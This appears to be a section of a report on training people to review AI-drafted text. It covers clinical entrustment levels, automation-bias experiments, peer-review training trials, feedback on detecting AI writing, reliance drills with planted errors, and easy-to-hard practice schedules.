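Supervisors with a formal scheme still rely heavily on informal judgment. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) covers obstetrics and gynaecology in the Netherlands, where programmes had used formal entrustment for about a decade and applied it to 74 activities. Of the 54 programme directors who answered a questionnaire, 53 were positive about progressive entrustment, but 32 did not accept that earning all the entrustments made a trainee a competent gynaecologist. When asked for the three factors that mattered most in letting a trainee work alone, 81% chose colleagues' experience with the trainee, 59% the number of workplace assessments, and only 19% non-technical skills such as communication.

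The researchers also interviewed 12 supervisors, who tended to prefer informal decisions because they could reverse them. A formal decision felt permanent, and some trainees had the paperwork but not their supervisors' trust. The problem seems to me to be how the formal levels worked, rather than having levels at all. If nobody can easily move a trainee down, supervisors will do it unofficially, and the trainee may not know how much they are trusted.

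Informal judgment can take account of the current patient and workload, but supervisors can judge similar trainees differently. *A Qualitative Systematic Review of the Role of Entrustment* treats this subjectivity as an unavoidable and necessary part of assessing people in complex work. That may be right for bedside manner, but it is less convincing for error-catching, where a supervisor can compare an impression with a measured catch rate.

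Supervisors also hesitate to record poor performance. *Failure to fail* (Rudland and Rennie, 2022) discusses a study in which junior teachers gave fewer low ratings than senior ones, and low ratings became rarer over 15 years. Better teaching could explain part of that decline, but *The stigma of underperformance in assessment and remediation* reports interviews in which supervisors described colleagues who avoided discussing a trainee's problems or putting them in writing, and trainees who chose lenient assessors. The committee then has too little evidence to refuse promotion, so, as ten Cate and Taylor note, promotion becomes the default. A reviewer programme can reverse this default by keeping trainees at their current stage until the evidence supports promotion.

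*Beyond the Numbers* (Al-Diery, Marotti and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem with requiring a set amount of evidence. It studied 17 trainee pharmacists in South Australia's public hospitals, who needed at least ten documented observations at level 3 for each core activity that applied to their work. By the end of the year, the typical trainee felt ready for level 3 in all six core activities. But some called the process a "numbers game". Feedback dwindled once they had reached level 3, and supervisors sometimes trusted them before they felt ready for more complex work. The study relied on trainees' reports and did not count dispensing errors, so it can't show whether they were unready or only unsure of themselves.

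Al-Sulaiman and colleagues found a different pattern among novice supervisors in a programme that did not formally use EPAs. Trainees rotated every three months, so supervisors had little time to get to know them. Supervisors worried about complaints and their own careers, and the less experienced ones relied on cautious, checklist-style judgments. Heavy workloads and legal limits sometimes led to "fake" entrustment, in which trainees only appeared to have responsibility. Organisations that set up reviewer training now will probably have novice supervisors too, since hardly anyone has long experience of supervising people who check AI.

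### Medical educators apply the scheme to AI

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, propose entrusting AI tools with one educational function at a time. Their level 0 is for functions no tool should perform, such as grading students without review. Level 1 is clerical help, level 2 a learning aid, level 3 a simulated patient or coach, level 4 help with designing courses, and level 5 support for high-stakes decisions about students. The levels rise with the harm an unreviewed error could do, so oversight increases with each level, unlike on the clinical scale, where trainees get less oversight as they advance.

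The difference makes sense because, as Patil and colleagues point out, a trainee learns from a supervisor's corrections and answers for the results. An AI tool does neither, and an update may make it worse without warning. Patil and colleagues therefore separate trust in the person using the AI from trust in the AI, which people have to verify again over time. A reviewer's promotion to level 4 does not make the model more reliable.

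Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, come closest to a curriculum for reviewers. Their subject is AI-drafted visit notes, and they divide the trainee's part into four skills:

- Error detection means finding and correcting false statements, omissions and invented material. Trainees start with a single type of planted error and a known reference, and progress to subtler ones.
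- Clinical reconciliation means judging whether the note gives the right weight to what mattered. A note can be accurate in every sentence and still bury the main problem.
- Independent generation means writing a sound note without AI. Regular "AI-off" exercises keep this skill in use.
- Trust calibration means knowing when to use, edit or override a draft. Trainees also rate how well they think they have checked a note and compare that with the errors they caught.

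Raka and colleagues would introduce AI drafts only after trainees have learned to write notes themselves, because trainees first learn to reason about a case by writing. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, similarly argues that dental trainees should become competent on their own before they work with AI under supervision. Neither paper establishes when a trainee is ready to start working with AI, and Raka and colleagues list the timing among the questions for research.

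Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, are more concerned with what a supervisor should do when a trainee has just used AI. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. Their method, DEFT-AI, stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching, applied to AI. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a trade-press summary, describes the steps:

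1. For diagnosis, the supervisor asks how the trainee reasoned about the case, which tool and prompts the trainee used, and whether the AI's suggestions added to that reasoning or replaced it.
2. For evidence, the supervisor asks what supports and contradicts the conclusion, and what the trainee knows about the tool's limits. The trainee may have to present the case again without AI.
3. For feedback, the trainee reflects on what went wrong or was missing, and the supervisor responds to that.
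4. For teaching, the supervisor fills the gaps and advises on how closely to work with AI on tasks of different risk.

These questions would suit a reviewer's supervisor because they can show when a trainee reached a correct verdict by luck. AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from an American society of allergy specialists, already recommends the same four steps to people who train allergists.

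All of these schemes are proposals without outcome data. Raka and colleagues say so, and add that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the AI-drafted notes they sign. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* also has no outcome data for its four proposed tiers of oversight for trainees' AI use, which run from discussing outputs with a supervisor to periodic audits and an emergency override.

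### A worked ladder for AI reviewers

Suppose a housing charity uses an AI model to draft replies to tenants facing eviction, and trains new advisers to check them. Following ten Cate and Taylor, it might name the entrustable professional activity (EPA) "checking AI-written answers about eviction". The description would limit the task to written replies, one country's law and one named version of the model, and exclude court documents. The main risk is that a tenant acts on a wrong answer, misses a deadline and loses their home. The supervisor is a housing lawyer.

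The ladder below is an illustration that no organisation has tested.

| Level | What the reviewer may do | Evidence for moving up | Grounds for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Watch the lawyer check answers, and give practice verdicts that don't count | Can explain each check and say when to ask for help | – |
| 2. Direct supervision | Check answers beside the lawyer, who confirms each verdict before a reply goes out | Finds and explains obvious planted errors, with few false alarms, and opens the cited sources | Cannot explain verdicts, or does not know which checks to make |
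| 3. Indirect supervision | Check answers alone, while the lawyer re-checks all of them, then only risky ones, then only those the reviewer refers | Meets the required catch and false-alarm rates on new, subtle errors, including some natural ones, and refers the right cases | Skips a required check, or does clearly worse on hidden test cases |
| 4. Unsupervised | Send or correct replies without a re-check, but refer anything outside the EPA | Keeps up these results for months, reports own mistakes and explains checks well to others | Hides a mistake, has a run of misses, returns from a long break or gets a new model version |
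| 5. Supervise others | Confirm and re-check the verdicts of reviewers at levels 1 to 3 | – | Same as level 4, or repeatedly promotes people whose results do not support it |

The charity would have to set its own pass marks and make the test long enough to support them. The lawyer should also use questions like those in DEFT-AI before each promotion, because nobody can tell from a high score how the trainee would handle a case unlike any in the test.

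Most of the handover happens within level 3, and spot checks of live work are a poor guide to when it should end. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 draft answers are wrong and the reviewer catches 16 of them. If the lawyer re-reads a random tenth of the replies, the sample has only about a 34% chance of including any of the four missed errors. If the reviewer gets much worse and misses 12, the sample still has a 28% chance of including none of them. The lawyer also needs errors planted among the live drafts, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching a tenant.

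A missed error is not always a reason to move someone down a level. Even a good reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses one in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence about skill. A skipped check is stronger evidence, even if the answer happened to be right. Hiding a mistake is more serious still, because a supervisor has to trust what someone reports before letting them work alone. When the model changes, every reviewer should go back to level 3 for a while, and no one should treat this as a failure. Routine moves down might also make formal levels feel less permanent than they did to the Dutch supervisors.

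### Where the clinical analogy breaks down

A clinical supervisor usually knows more about the case than the trainee does, but a supervisor of AI use may already lack that advantage in experience with the tools. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* acknowledges that many learners will have more experience with AI than their teachers, and *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* reports that most clinicians have limited confidence in teaching or supervising reasoning that involves AI. Quinn's solution is for students to contribute familiarity with the tools and teachers to contribute knowledge of dentistry.

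That works only while the teacher knows the subject well enough to judge the model's answers. Even the clinicians in Recchia and colleagues' study, working alone, caught only 44% of the flawed medical answers. A supervisor who missed that many errors and graded a trainee's verdicts by personal judgment would mark many of the trainee's correct flags as false alarms, and the trainee might learn to stop flagging those errors.

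Trainers can avoid this by using practice cases whose answers they established in advance, perhaps with several experts and plenty of time. The supervisor then doesn't have to work out on the spot whether the model is right. On live cases without a known answer, the supervisor can still judge whether the reviewer opened the sources, tested a consequence of the answer, and referred the case if those checks were inconclusive. But good checking habits don't guarantee a correct verdict, so for the hardest cases nobody could confirm that a reviewer deserved level 4, however well the reviewer did on the practice cases.

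Doctors also get some feedback from events, such as a patient getting worse or a pharmacist questioning a prescription. This feedback is often late and incomplete, but it can expose a mistake that the supervisor missed. By contrast, a tenant who gives up a home after a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, and the reviewer will hear nothing. The supervisor may then grow more confident in the reviewer only because no one has complained.

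The other large difference is that the clinical task changes little. A trainee can learn colonoscopy over 500 procedures because one patient's colon is much like another's. Developers replace AI models every few months, and the new model may make different mistakes. Raka and colleagues argue that the basic skills of review will outlast any one model, but that reviewers will have to adjust how much they trust each new one. Warnings that suited an older model might make reviewers too suspicious of a better one. The nearest clinical parallel is an obstetric trainee moving to a specialist centre, but when a model is replaced, supervisors have to adjust along with the trainees.

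This limits how much evidence can support a level. Confirming a catch rate above 80% can take about 62 test errors, or 248 answers if a quarter of them are wrong. At ten minutes per answer, that is about 41 hours. Repeating the test for every new model would take each reviewer roughly a working week every few months. A charity would probably use a shorter test and have the lawyer re-check more answers for the first few weeks, accepting that it knows less about its reviewers than it did before the update.

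## Practice on planted errors with feedback

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. A trainer puts a known mistake into an AI output, the trainee reviews the output, and the trainer then reveals the mistake. They repeat this with new material. No published trial seems to have used exactly this method to teach people to review a language model's output. The closest evidence comes from studies of operators of automated machinery, referees of scientific papers, and people learning to tell AI-written text from human writing.

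### How the loop works

Take the housing charity again. The trainer starts with a draft reply that the lawyer has confirmed line by line, and changes the number of days a tenant has to answer a notice. A round of practice then goes like this:

1. The trainee reviews the draft with the usual sources to hand, without knowing whether it contains an error.
2. The trainee gives a verdict, marks the faulty sentence and says how sure they are. They have to commit themselves before they see the answer, because afterwards it is easy to believe that one would have noticed.
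3. The trainer shows where the error is, which source exposes it and which check would have led there. If the trainee objected to a sound sentence, the trainer shows why it is sound.
4. The trainee gets a new draft, which may have nothing wrong with it.

The clean drafts matter as much as the faulty ones, because a trainee who finds an error in every draft will learn to expect one. Trainees should also be able to contest an answer, in case the lawyer missed an unplanted error in a supposedly clean draft.

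Feedback is useful mainly because people don't notice their own misses. Approving a wrong deadline feels the same as approving a right one. A trainee can read a list of typical AI mistakes, agree with all of it, and still not know which of those mistakes they let through. Feedback can also expose a bad rule of thumb, such as trusting any sentence with a citation, by showing the trainee cases where the rule failed.

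*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) describes tools already used in programming classes that give students AI suggestions of mixed or low quality and require them to find the errors. It also cites observational studies in which students varied widely in how well they spotted a model's mistakes, so students in the same class may need different amounts of practice.

### Meeting failures and only hearing about them

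In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared people who had experienced an automated aid's failures in training with people who had only heard about them. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for ignoring the instructions. The students ran a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. They could check all of this by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

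The students first practised finding and fixing faults by hand. On a second day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students, while for the other half it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

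In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a false diagnosis.

| Measure | Only told that the aid could fail | Met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
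| Followed the false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning alone did little, but the untrained group caught up after a single real failure. Training taught people early and safely what the work would soon have taught them anyway. Spacecraft operators can learn this on the job because the readings eventually go so far out of range that they can hardly miss the problem. A reviewer who misses a false sentence may never find out, so in text review the practice material may be the only place to learn this.

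The benefit was also narrow. Students who had encountered missed alarms watched the system more closely when the aid reported nothing, but they checked its diagnoses no more than the others did. Both groups looked at about 60% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues recount that an earlier experiment found the opposite pattern. People who encountered false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. That training reduced complacency without removing it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 study of false diagnoses followed a wrong diagnosis.

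In an AI draft, an omission is like a missed alarm and a false statement is like a false diagnosis. If the analogy holds, reviewers who practise only on false statements may get no better at noticing omissions. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the machine performs.

A larger experiment with the same simulation found a clearer effect on how often people followed false diagnoses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, trained 88 engineering students and warned all of them to cross-check the aid. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed this last diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

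Here too, the machine provided the feedback. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis soon discovers the mistake, because the repair doesn't work and the alarm stays red.

The protection may have worn off. After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. After 20 correct diagnoses, 2 and 3 students followed it, respectively. These numbers are too small to establish a decline, and the students who had seen a failure checked more of the relevant information throughout (97% against 92%). Still, a possible decline within sessions of two hours or less is a reason to repeat the practice.

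Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at how the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had checked it. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened all the information that contradicted the aid, but four of them seem not to have taken it in properly, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". A trainer who only records whether a trainee opened the source would miss this problem, but would find it by asking the trainee what the source contained and how it bears on the draft.

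A review of this field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two positions are compatible, because practice with an aid that never fails gives people no reason to check it, and even the students who had met failures sometimes followed bad advice. Training on failures is still worthwhile because it seems to make automation bias less common, but a workplace can't rely on it alone.

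### Scientific referees and planted errors

Refereeing a scientific paper is closer to reviewing AI output than watching a spacecraft is, because the referee reads fluent prose on a technical subject and has to find what is wrong with it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a randomised trial with about 600 referees at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They disguised three published reports of clinical trials and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each.

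All the referees reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a day of training on what editors want and how to appraise a trial, a second group received the same material as a package to study alone, and a third group got no training. The second paper arrived two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper, of 9 | Major errors found in third paper, of 9 | Recommended rejecting second paper |
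|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Training day | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped referees find about one more error in every nine, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. The true catch rates may be a little higher, because some referees probably stopped listing errors once they had enough to recommend rejection.

The researchers concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent by the third paper, because the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained referees improved, perhaps from practice or because the third paper was easier, and not because the trained referees got worse. Cochrane's 2023 review of ten trials, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, includes one trial of 418 referees, who found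 an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These appear to be the BMJ's third-paper results with the two trained groups combined. The range of uncertainty for the difference, 0.20 to 0.90 errors, excludes zero, so some benefit may have lasted, although Cochrane has low confidence in the estimate.

We can't fully tell from the trial whether training made referees more skilled or only harsher. Every test paper deserved rejection, so a referee who had only become harsher would also have done better at recommending rejection. Trained referees did name more of the specific errors, which is better evidence of skill, but the researchers did not count unfounded complaints. Including one or two sound papers would have helped distinguish skill from harshness.

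*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports which errors referees found and missed. They most often found biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the referees who rejected a paper named this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Referees were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study. A trainer could use a breakdown like this to choose what to practise next, whereas an overall score only shows that someone needs more practice.

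This trial did not test the training loop. The planted errors were in the tests, while the training was general teaching with exercises, and the researchers do not describe going through the errors that each referee had missed. Other trials of feedback for referees did not do this either. In those that *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines, "feedback" meant a copy of the editor's rating of the review. Referees could learn from a rating that they had done badly, but not that they had overlooked the randomisation. The BMJ trial is better evidence that a single day of instruction is not enough.

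### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Immediate feedback on each answer had a clearer effect in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected Czech passages from many genres and had GPT-4o write alternative continuations. Each of 254 native speakers then saw 17 random pairs of roughly 100-word texts, one written by a human and one by AI. They picked the one they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn the answer after every pair or to see their results only at the end.

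People who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Being more suspicious could not have raised anyone's score, because every pair contained one text of each kind. For a choice between two items, d′ is √2 × z(proportion correct), so the group averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group, while the other group showed no measurable improvement.

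The participants seem to have started with mistaken ideas about how AI writes. Those without feedback tended to treat the text they found easier to read as the human one, and expected AI prose to be static and heavy with nouns. A few were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a mistaken rule. With feedback, participants relied less on readability and none were wrong that consistently, even though nobody had told them which clues to use.

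Feedback also made high confidence a better sign of accuracy. Average confidence was about the same in both groups, but the most confident answers were mostly right in the group that received feedback and right less than half of the time in the group that didn't. This matters for reviewers because they usually decide what to check by how sure they feel.

Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared ways of training people for the same task before they began it. Some participants read instructions about useful and misleading clues, while others saw labelled examples with explanations. Only the examples had a significant effect. Together with the spacecraft experiments, this suggests that describing errors is a poor substitute for showing examples of them. These results don't show that feedback is better than worked examples, which are easier to produce.

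The Czech experiment does not show how long the improvement lasts or how widely it applies. The feedback group received answers throughout and was not tested without feedback or weeks later. All the AI texts came from one version of one model with one standard prompt, so participants may have learned patterns in that model's writing rather than in AI writing generally.

Some people become very good at recognising AI-written text without any course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing, but had no special training or feedback, was wrong about only one article. These five did well even when the researchers had paraphrased or "humanised" the AI text to disguise it.

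A majority vote is more accurate than the people who cast it, so one mistake in 300 overstates how accurate each reader was. If their mistakes were independent, five readers who were each right about 93% of the time would produce a vote that accurate. Even 93% is far above the 55% of the Czech group without feedback. The articles gave readers more evidence than the 100-word texts in the Czech experiment did, and writing with a model may teach more than using one in other ways. In the Czech experiment, how often people used AI did not predict how well they did.

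### Why recognising AI style is not enough

A reviewer cannot find false claims by recognizing AI style, because all the output they review is AI-written. Suppose that a model drafts two replies to a tenant, identical except that one gives the right deadline and the other the wrong one. An expert in AI style would correctly attribute both to a machine but could not tell from the style which one to send.

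Recognizing AI style and catching false claims also depend on different evidence. Style runs through a whole text, so each sentence offers another chance to notice it. Russell and colleagues' experts relied heavily on typical AI words, along with broader qualities such as formality, originality and clarity. A false claim may be a single number, and the evidence against it is outside the text, in a statute or a patient's record, so a reviewer has to know the fact or look it up.

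Feedback on 17 pairs of texts can teach people clues that help with the eighteenth. But learning that a particular deadline was wrong helps only with that deadline, unless the trainee draws a broader lesson, such as checking every deadline against the current statute. Trainers therefore have to give feedback on how to check a claim as well as on whether it was correct. More encouragingly, people in the Czech experiment stopped trusting a mistaken sense of certainty, but it is not known whether this happens as quickly with false claims.

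### Experiments with language models' mistakes

Newer experiments use wrong answers from language models, but mostly measure how much people rely on a model. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after each question. Within a few rounds, they had adjusted how much they followed a model's advice based on its accuracy. According to the paper, such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. People usually ask a model about things they don't know, and the results of bad financial or career advice may take a long time to appear.

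Someone who learns how often a model is wrong may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong, and may distrust them all equally.

Help from an AI tutor may not teach novices to catch errors on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, then discussed their judgments with a chatbot. The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers ran the study, reports that the chatbot helped people spot misinformation in the moment, but that they did not necessarily get better on their own, and some got worse the more they used it. Trainers who use a chatbot to explain planted errors should therefore test trainees without it.

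Planted errors can also show a trainer how people come to accept false information. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports on 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model into which the researchers had put plausible misinformation. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who relied on the model too much often skipped the step of understanding the task, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and searched the material in finer detail. The study did not try to change these habits, but a trainer could give feedback on them, with different advice for a trainee who hesitated and then approved the draft than for one who never noticed a problem.

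### Reliance drills and fault injection

Organisations could also use planted errors after a course has ended. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly making an AI assistant worse for a short time to see whether its users notice. It compares these "reliance drills" to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Airport baggage screening uses a similar idea, and in some auditing exercises teams try to find a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model.

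Their main example is a hospital where an AI system drafts doctors' replies to patients. The organisers would go through five steps:

1. They decide what kind of mistake to introduce. It should not be obvious, but it should matter, so here it is a small medical inaccuracy that could harm a patient.
2. They assess the risk. The email system can block messages during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a reply is urgent.
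3. They run the drill, perhaps on one email in every thousand. A doctor who tries to send the faulty reply may be relying on the AI too much.
4. They look for side effects, such as doctors who become anxious or stop trusting good drafts, and hold a debriefing.
5. They respond to the results, starting with a simple notice to the doctor. Repeated failures could lead to a course. If many doctors fail, the hospital may have to change how it uses the AI, or stop using it.

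A person can write the faulty reply, or the organisers can instruct the model to produce it. In a demonstration, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a convincing false answer. The model attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition, although it usually answered the same question correctly.

If one email in a thousand contains a planted error, the drills serve more as reminders than as tests. A doctor who handles 40 drafts a day would see about nine planted errors a year and would need more than three years to reach 30. The hospital could pool results across doctors to learn about a whole department, but it would learn little about any one doctor. More frequent drills would give better measurements but interrupt doctors more often.

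A failed drill can also be hard to interpret. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. This definition suits doctors who already know the right answer. When a model's output draws on knowledge its reviewer lacks, the reviewer may accept a planted error out of ignorance, in which case a reminder to be more vigilant won't help. Organisers could distinguish over-reliance from ignorance by asking the same question without the AI's answer. If the person still gets it wrong, they need knowledge or a better source.

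*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (Hayes, 2026) proposes confining planted errors to a simulator. It covers radiographers, who operate scanners and are starting to work with AI that carries out several steps in a row, such as choosing the scanning protocol, adjusting the settings and filling in the report. Hayes argues that this removes the natural pauses in which people used to check things. In the proposed fault-injection exercises, trainers misconfigure the AI in advance. Students have to notice the fault, question the system, correct it and document what they did, and they are graded partly on how well they explain the decision.

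In one of Hayes's scenarios, a scanner prepares the settings for a chest scan, and the radiographer notices that the patient has poor kidney function and reduces the dose of contrast dye. In a fault-injection version, the trainer could make the system ignore the kidney result and see whether the student looks for it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and having clinicians assess the patient themselves before they see the AI's recommendation.

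There are no trial results for either reliance drills or these simulations. Hayes, who runs a company called Virtual Medical Coaching, cites evidence that simulation improves other radiography skills but says its effect on uncritical acceptance of AI still needs direct study. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI help, and a third would have the same help plus one or two planted errors with feedback. An optional fourth group would get the planted errors without feedback, to show whether the feedback mattered. The researchers would compare overall scores as well as over-reliance, in case the drills made students reject good advice. A version for training reviewers would need more practice items, new kinds of error in the test and a second test some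 months later.

### Risks of planting errors

Trainees may learn to spot the habits of whoever plants the errors. A trainer who mostly changes numbers will produce people who check numbers, and a clumsy edit may stand out from the prose around it. This is a serious concern because people in the spacecraft experiments became better at catching the kind of failure they had met but no better at catching another. The trainer also controls how hard the errors are to catch, and can make a class look skilled by planting big mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

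Trainers can make it harder to recognize planted errors by the planter's habits or by signs of editing if they have several people plant errors and have a model rewrite both the faulty and the clean drafts. They can also keep one person's errors out of the practice material and use them only in the test. If trainees do much worse on those errors, they have probably learned the other planters' habits. Testing trainees on natural errors provides a further check. Like any training built on examples, this practice doesn't prepare people for kinds of mistakes that nobody has seen or thought of.

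Drills may also reduce trust in the AI. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, one wrong diagnosis sharply reduced trust. Trust recovered slowly while the aid worked properly, but never reached the level of the group that had not yet seen a failure. Lower trust is a problem only if it leads people to reject good advice or waste time. The students who had seen a failure took no longer to verify a diagnosis, but the experiment does not show whether they would have rejected more correct ones. Trainers should therefore track false alarms after each drill and tell trainees that practice material contains far more errors than real work.

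Trust between people matters too. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious if they feel someone could trick them at any moment, and that some may turn to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills. They recommend debriefings and a mild first response to failure. Announcing that drills take place, without saying when, would also be sensible. Staff who have agreed to occasional tests are less likely to feel deceived by one, and they still have to check each draft.

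The most serious risk is that a planted error escapes and harms someone. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 AI-drafted emails a year and plants an error in one of every thousand, or 100 in total. If doctors catch 44% of them, as the clinicians did with flawed medical answers in the FindTheFlaws study, they will approve the other 56, and only the hospital's software could stop those messages from going out. The software also has to keep the false text out of patients' records, where a colleague might read it before anyone removes it. The doctor who approved the message should learn of the error immediately, before repeating it to a patient.

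Hunter and colleagues accept that live drills are too dangerous in some settings, such as nuclear command and control, where they would confine practice to a separate training environment. The same rule makes sense wherever a wrong output takes effect before anyone can stop it. A simulator is less realistic, and people who know they are in one may check more carefully than they do at work. This matters little for novices, because the early stages of graded exposure use practice material anyway. Live drills are more useful later, once a reviewer works alone and nobody else would notice if their checking slipped.

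## Ordering practice from obvious to subtle errors

In graded exposure, trainees practise on obvious planted errors before subtle ones, so someone has to rank the errors by difficulty first. The ranking is worth the extra work only if trainees end up catching errors better than they would after practising on subtle errors alone, or on a shuffled mix of obvious and subtle ones. No one seems to have tested this with AI-written text. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people learned to tell sights or sounds apart.

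### Why easy cases might come first

An easy case can show people what to pay attention to. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* (Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of telling a 1,000 Hz tone from a 1,005 Hz one. Listeners who don't know that the difference is in pitch may focus on loudness or length for many trials. If the first pair is 1,000 Hz and 1,300 Hz, they notice the pitch immediately and know what to listen for when the gap narrows. Similarly, a trainee at the housing charity who sees a deadline that is wrong by six months might learn to check deadlines, and later catch one that is wrong by a week.

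At least in hearing, starting with easy examples seems to teach people something that telling them what to listen for does not. The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Pashler and Mozer, which Wisniewski and colleagues describe, the advantage of starting easy disappeared once people knew which feature mattered. Wisniewski and colleagues, however, found an advantage even though they told participants from the start that speed was what mattered. They asked 22 young adults to classify sounds as fast or slow. For half of the participants, the differences in speed started large and narrowed gradually for low-pitched sounds, but were small throughout for high-pitched ones. For the other half, it was the reverse. The researchers excluded two people who did no better than chance in the test. The other 20 did better in the pitch range where they had started easy, by about half a standard deviation.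 A second experiment with 18 people, tested a day later on a slightly different task, also found an advantage.

Cognitive load theory also supports starting with easy cases. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a newcomer still learning eviction law and the charity's checking routine may have little attention left for a subtle omission or the feedback on it. Simple cases and worked examples reduce this load. The same research describes an expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices becomes useless or harmful to advanced learners, who have to process explanations they no longer need. An experienced housing adviser should therefore probably skip the first stage. These ideas come mainly from research on teaching subjects such as mathematics, so applying them to error-catching is an extrapolation.

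### What happens when researchers change the order

*Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2026) compared four practice schedules in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots, mostly yellow or mostly blue, and pressed one of two keys. The correct key depended on both colour and direction. For example, one key might be correct for yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down, and the other key for the remaining two combinations. The task was harder when fewer dots moved in the same direction. Each group of 50 did 100 practice trials and then the same 16 hard test trials.

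| Practice schedule | Share of people above 65% correct at the end of practice | Share above 65% correct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 72% | 60% |
| Same difficulties in random order | 46% | 40% |
| Hard only | 24% | 30% |
| Some colour and direction combinations first, the others later | 63% | 16% |

The easy-to-hard group was significantly more accurate on the test than each of the other groups. The random-order group did not differ significantly from the hard-only group.

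The last row shows a risk of teaching in stages. People in this group might have seen mostly yellow dots at first, so they could rely on direction alone. Later they saw mostly blue dots, for which the rule was reversed. They did well in practice without learning the full rule, and did worst in the test. Something similar could happen at the charity if the right deadline depends on both the type of tenancy and the reason for the eviction. A trainee who practises on only one type may learn a deadline instead of the rule, and score well until the other type appears. Even simple practice material has to include the combinations of tenancy and reason that change the deadline.

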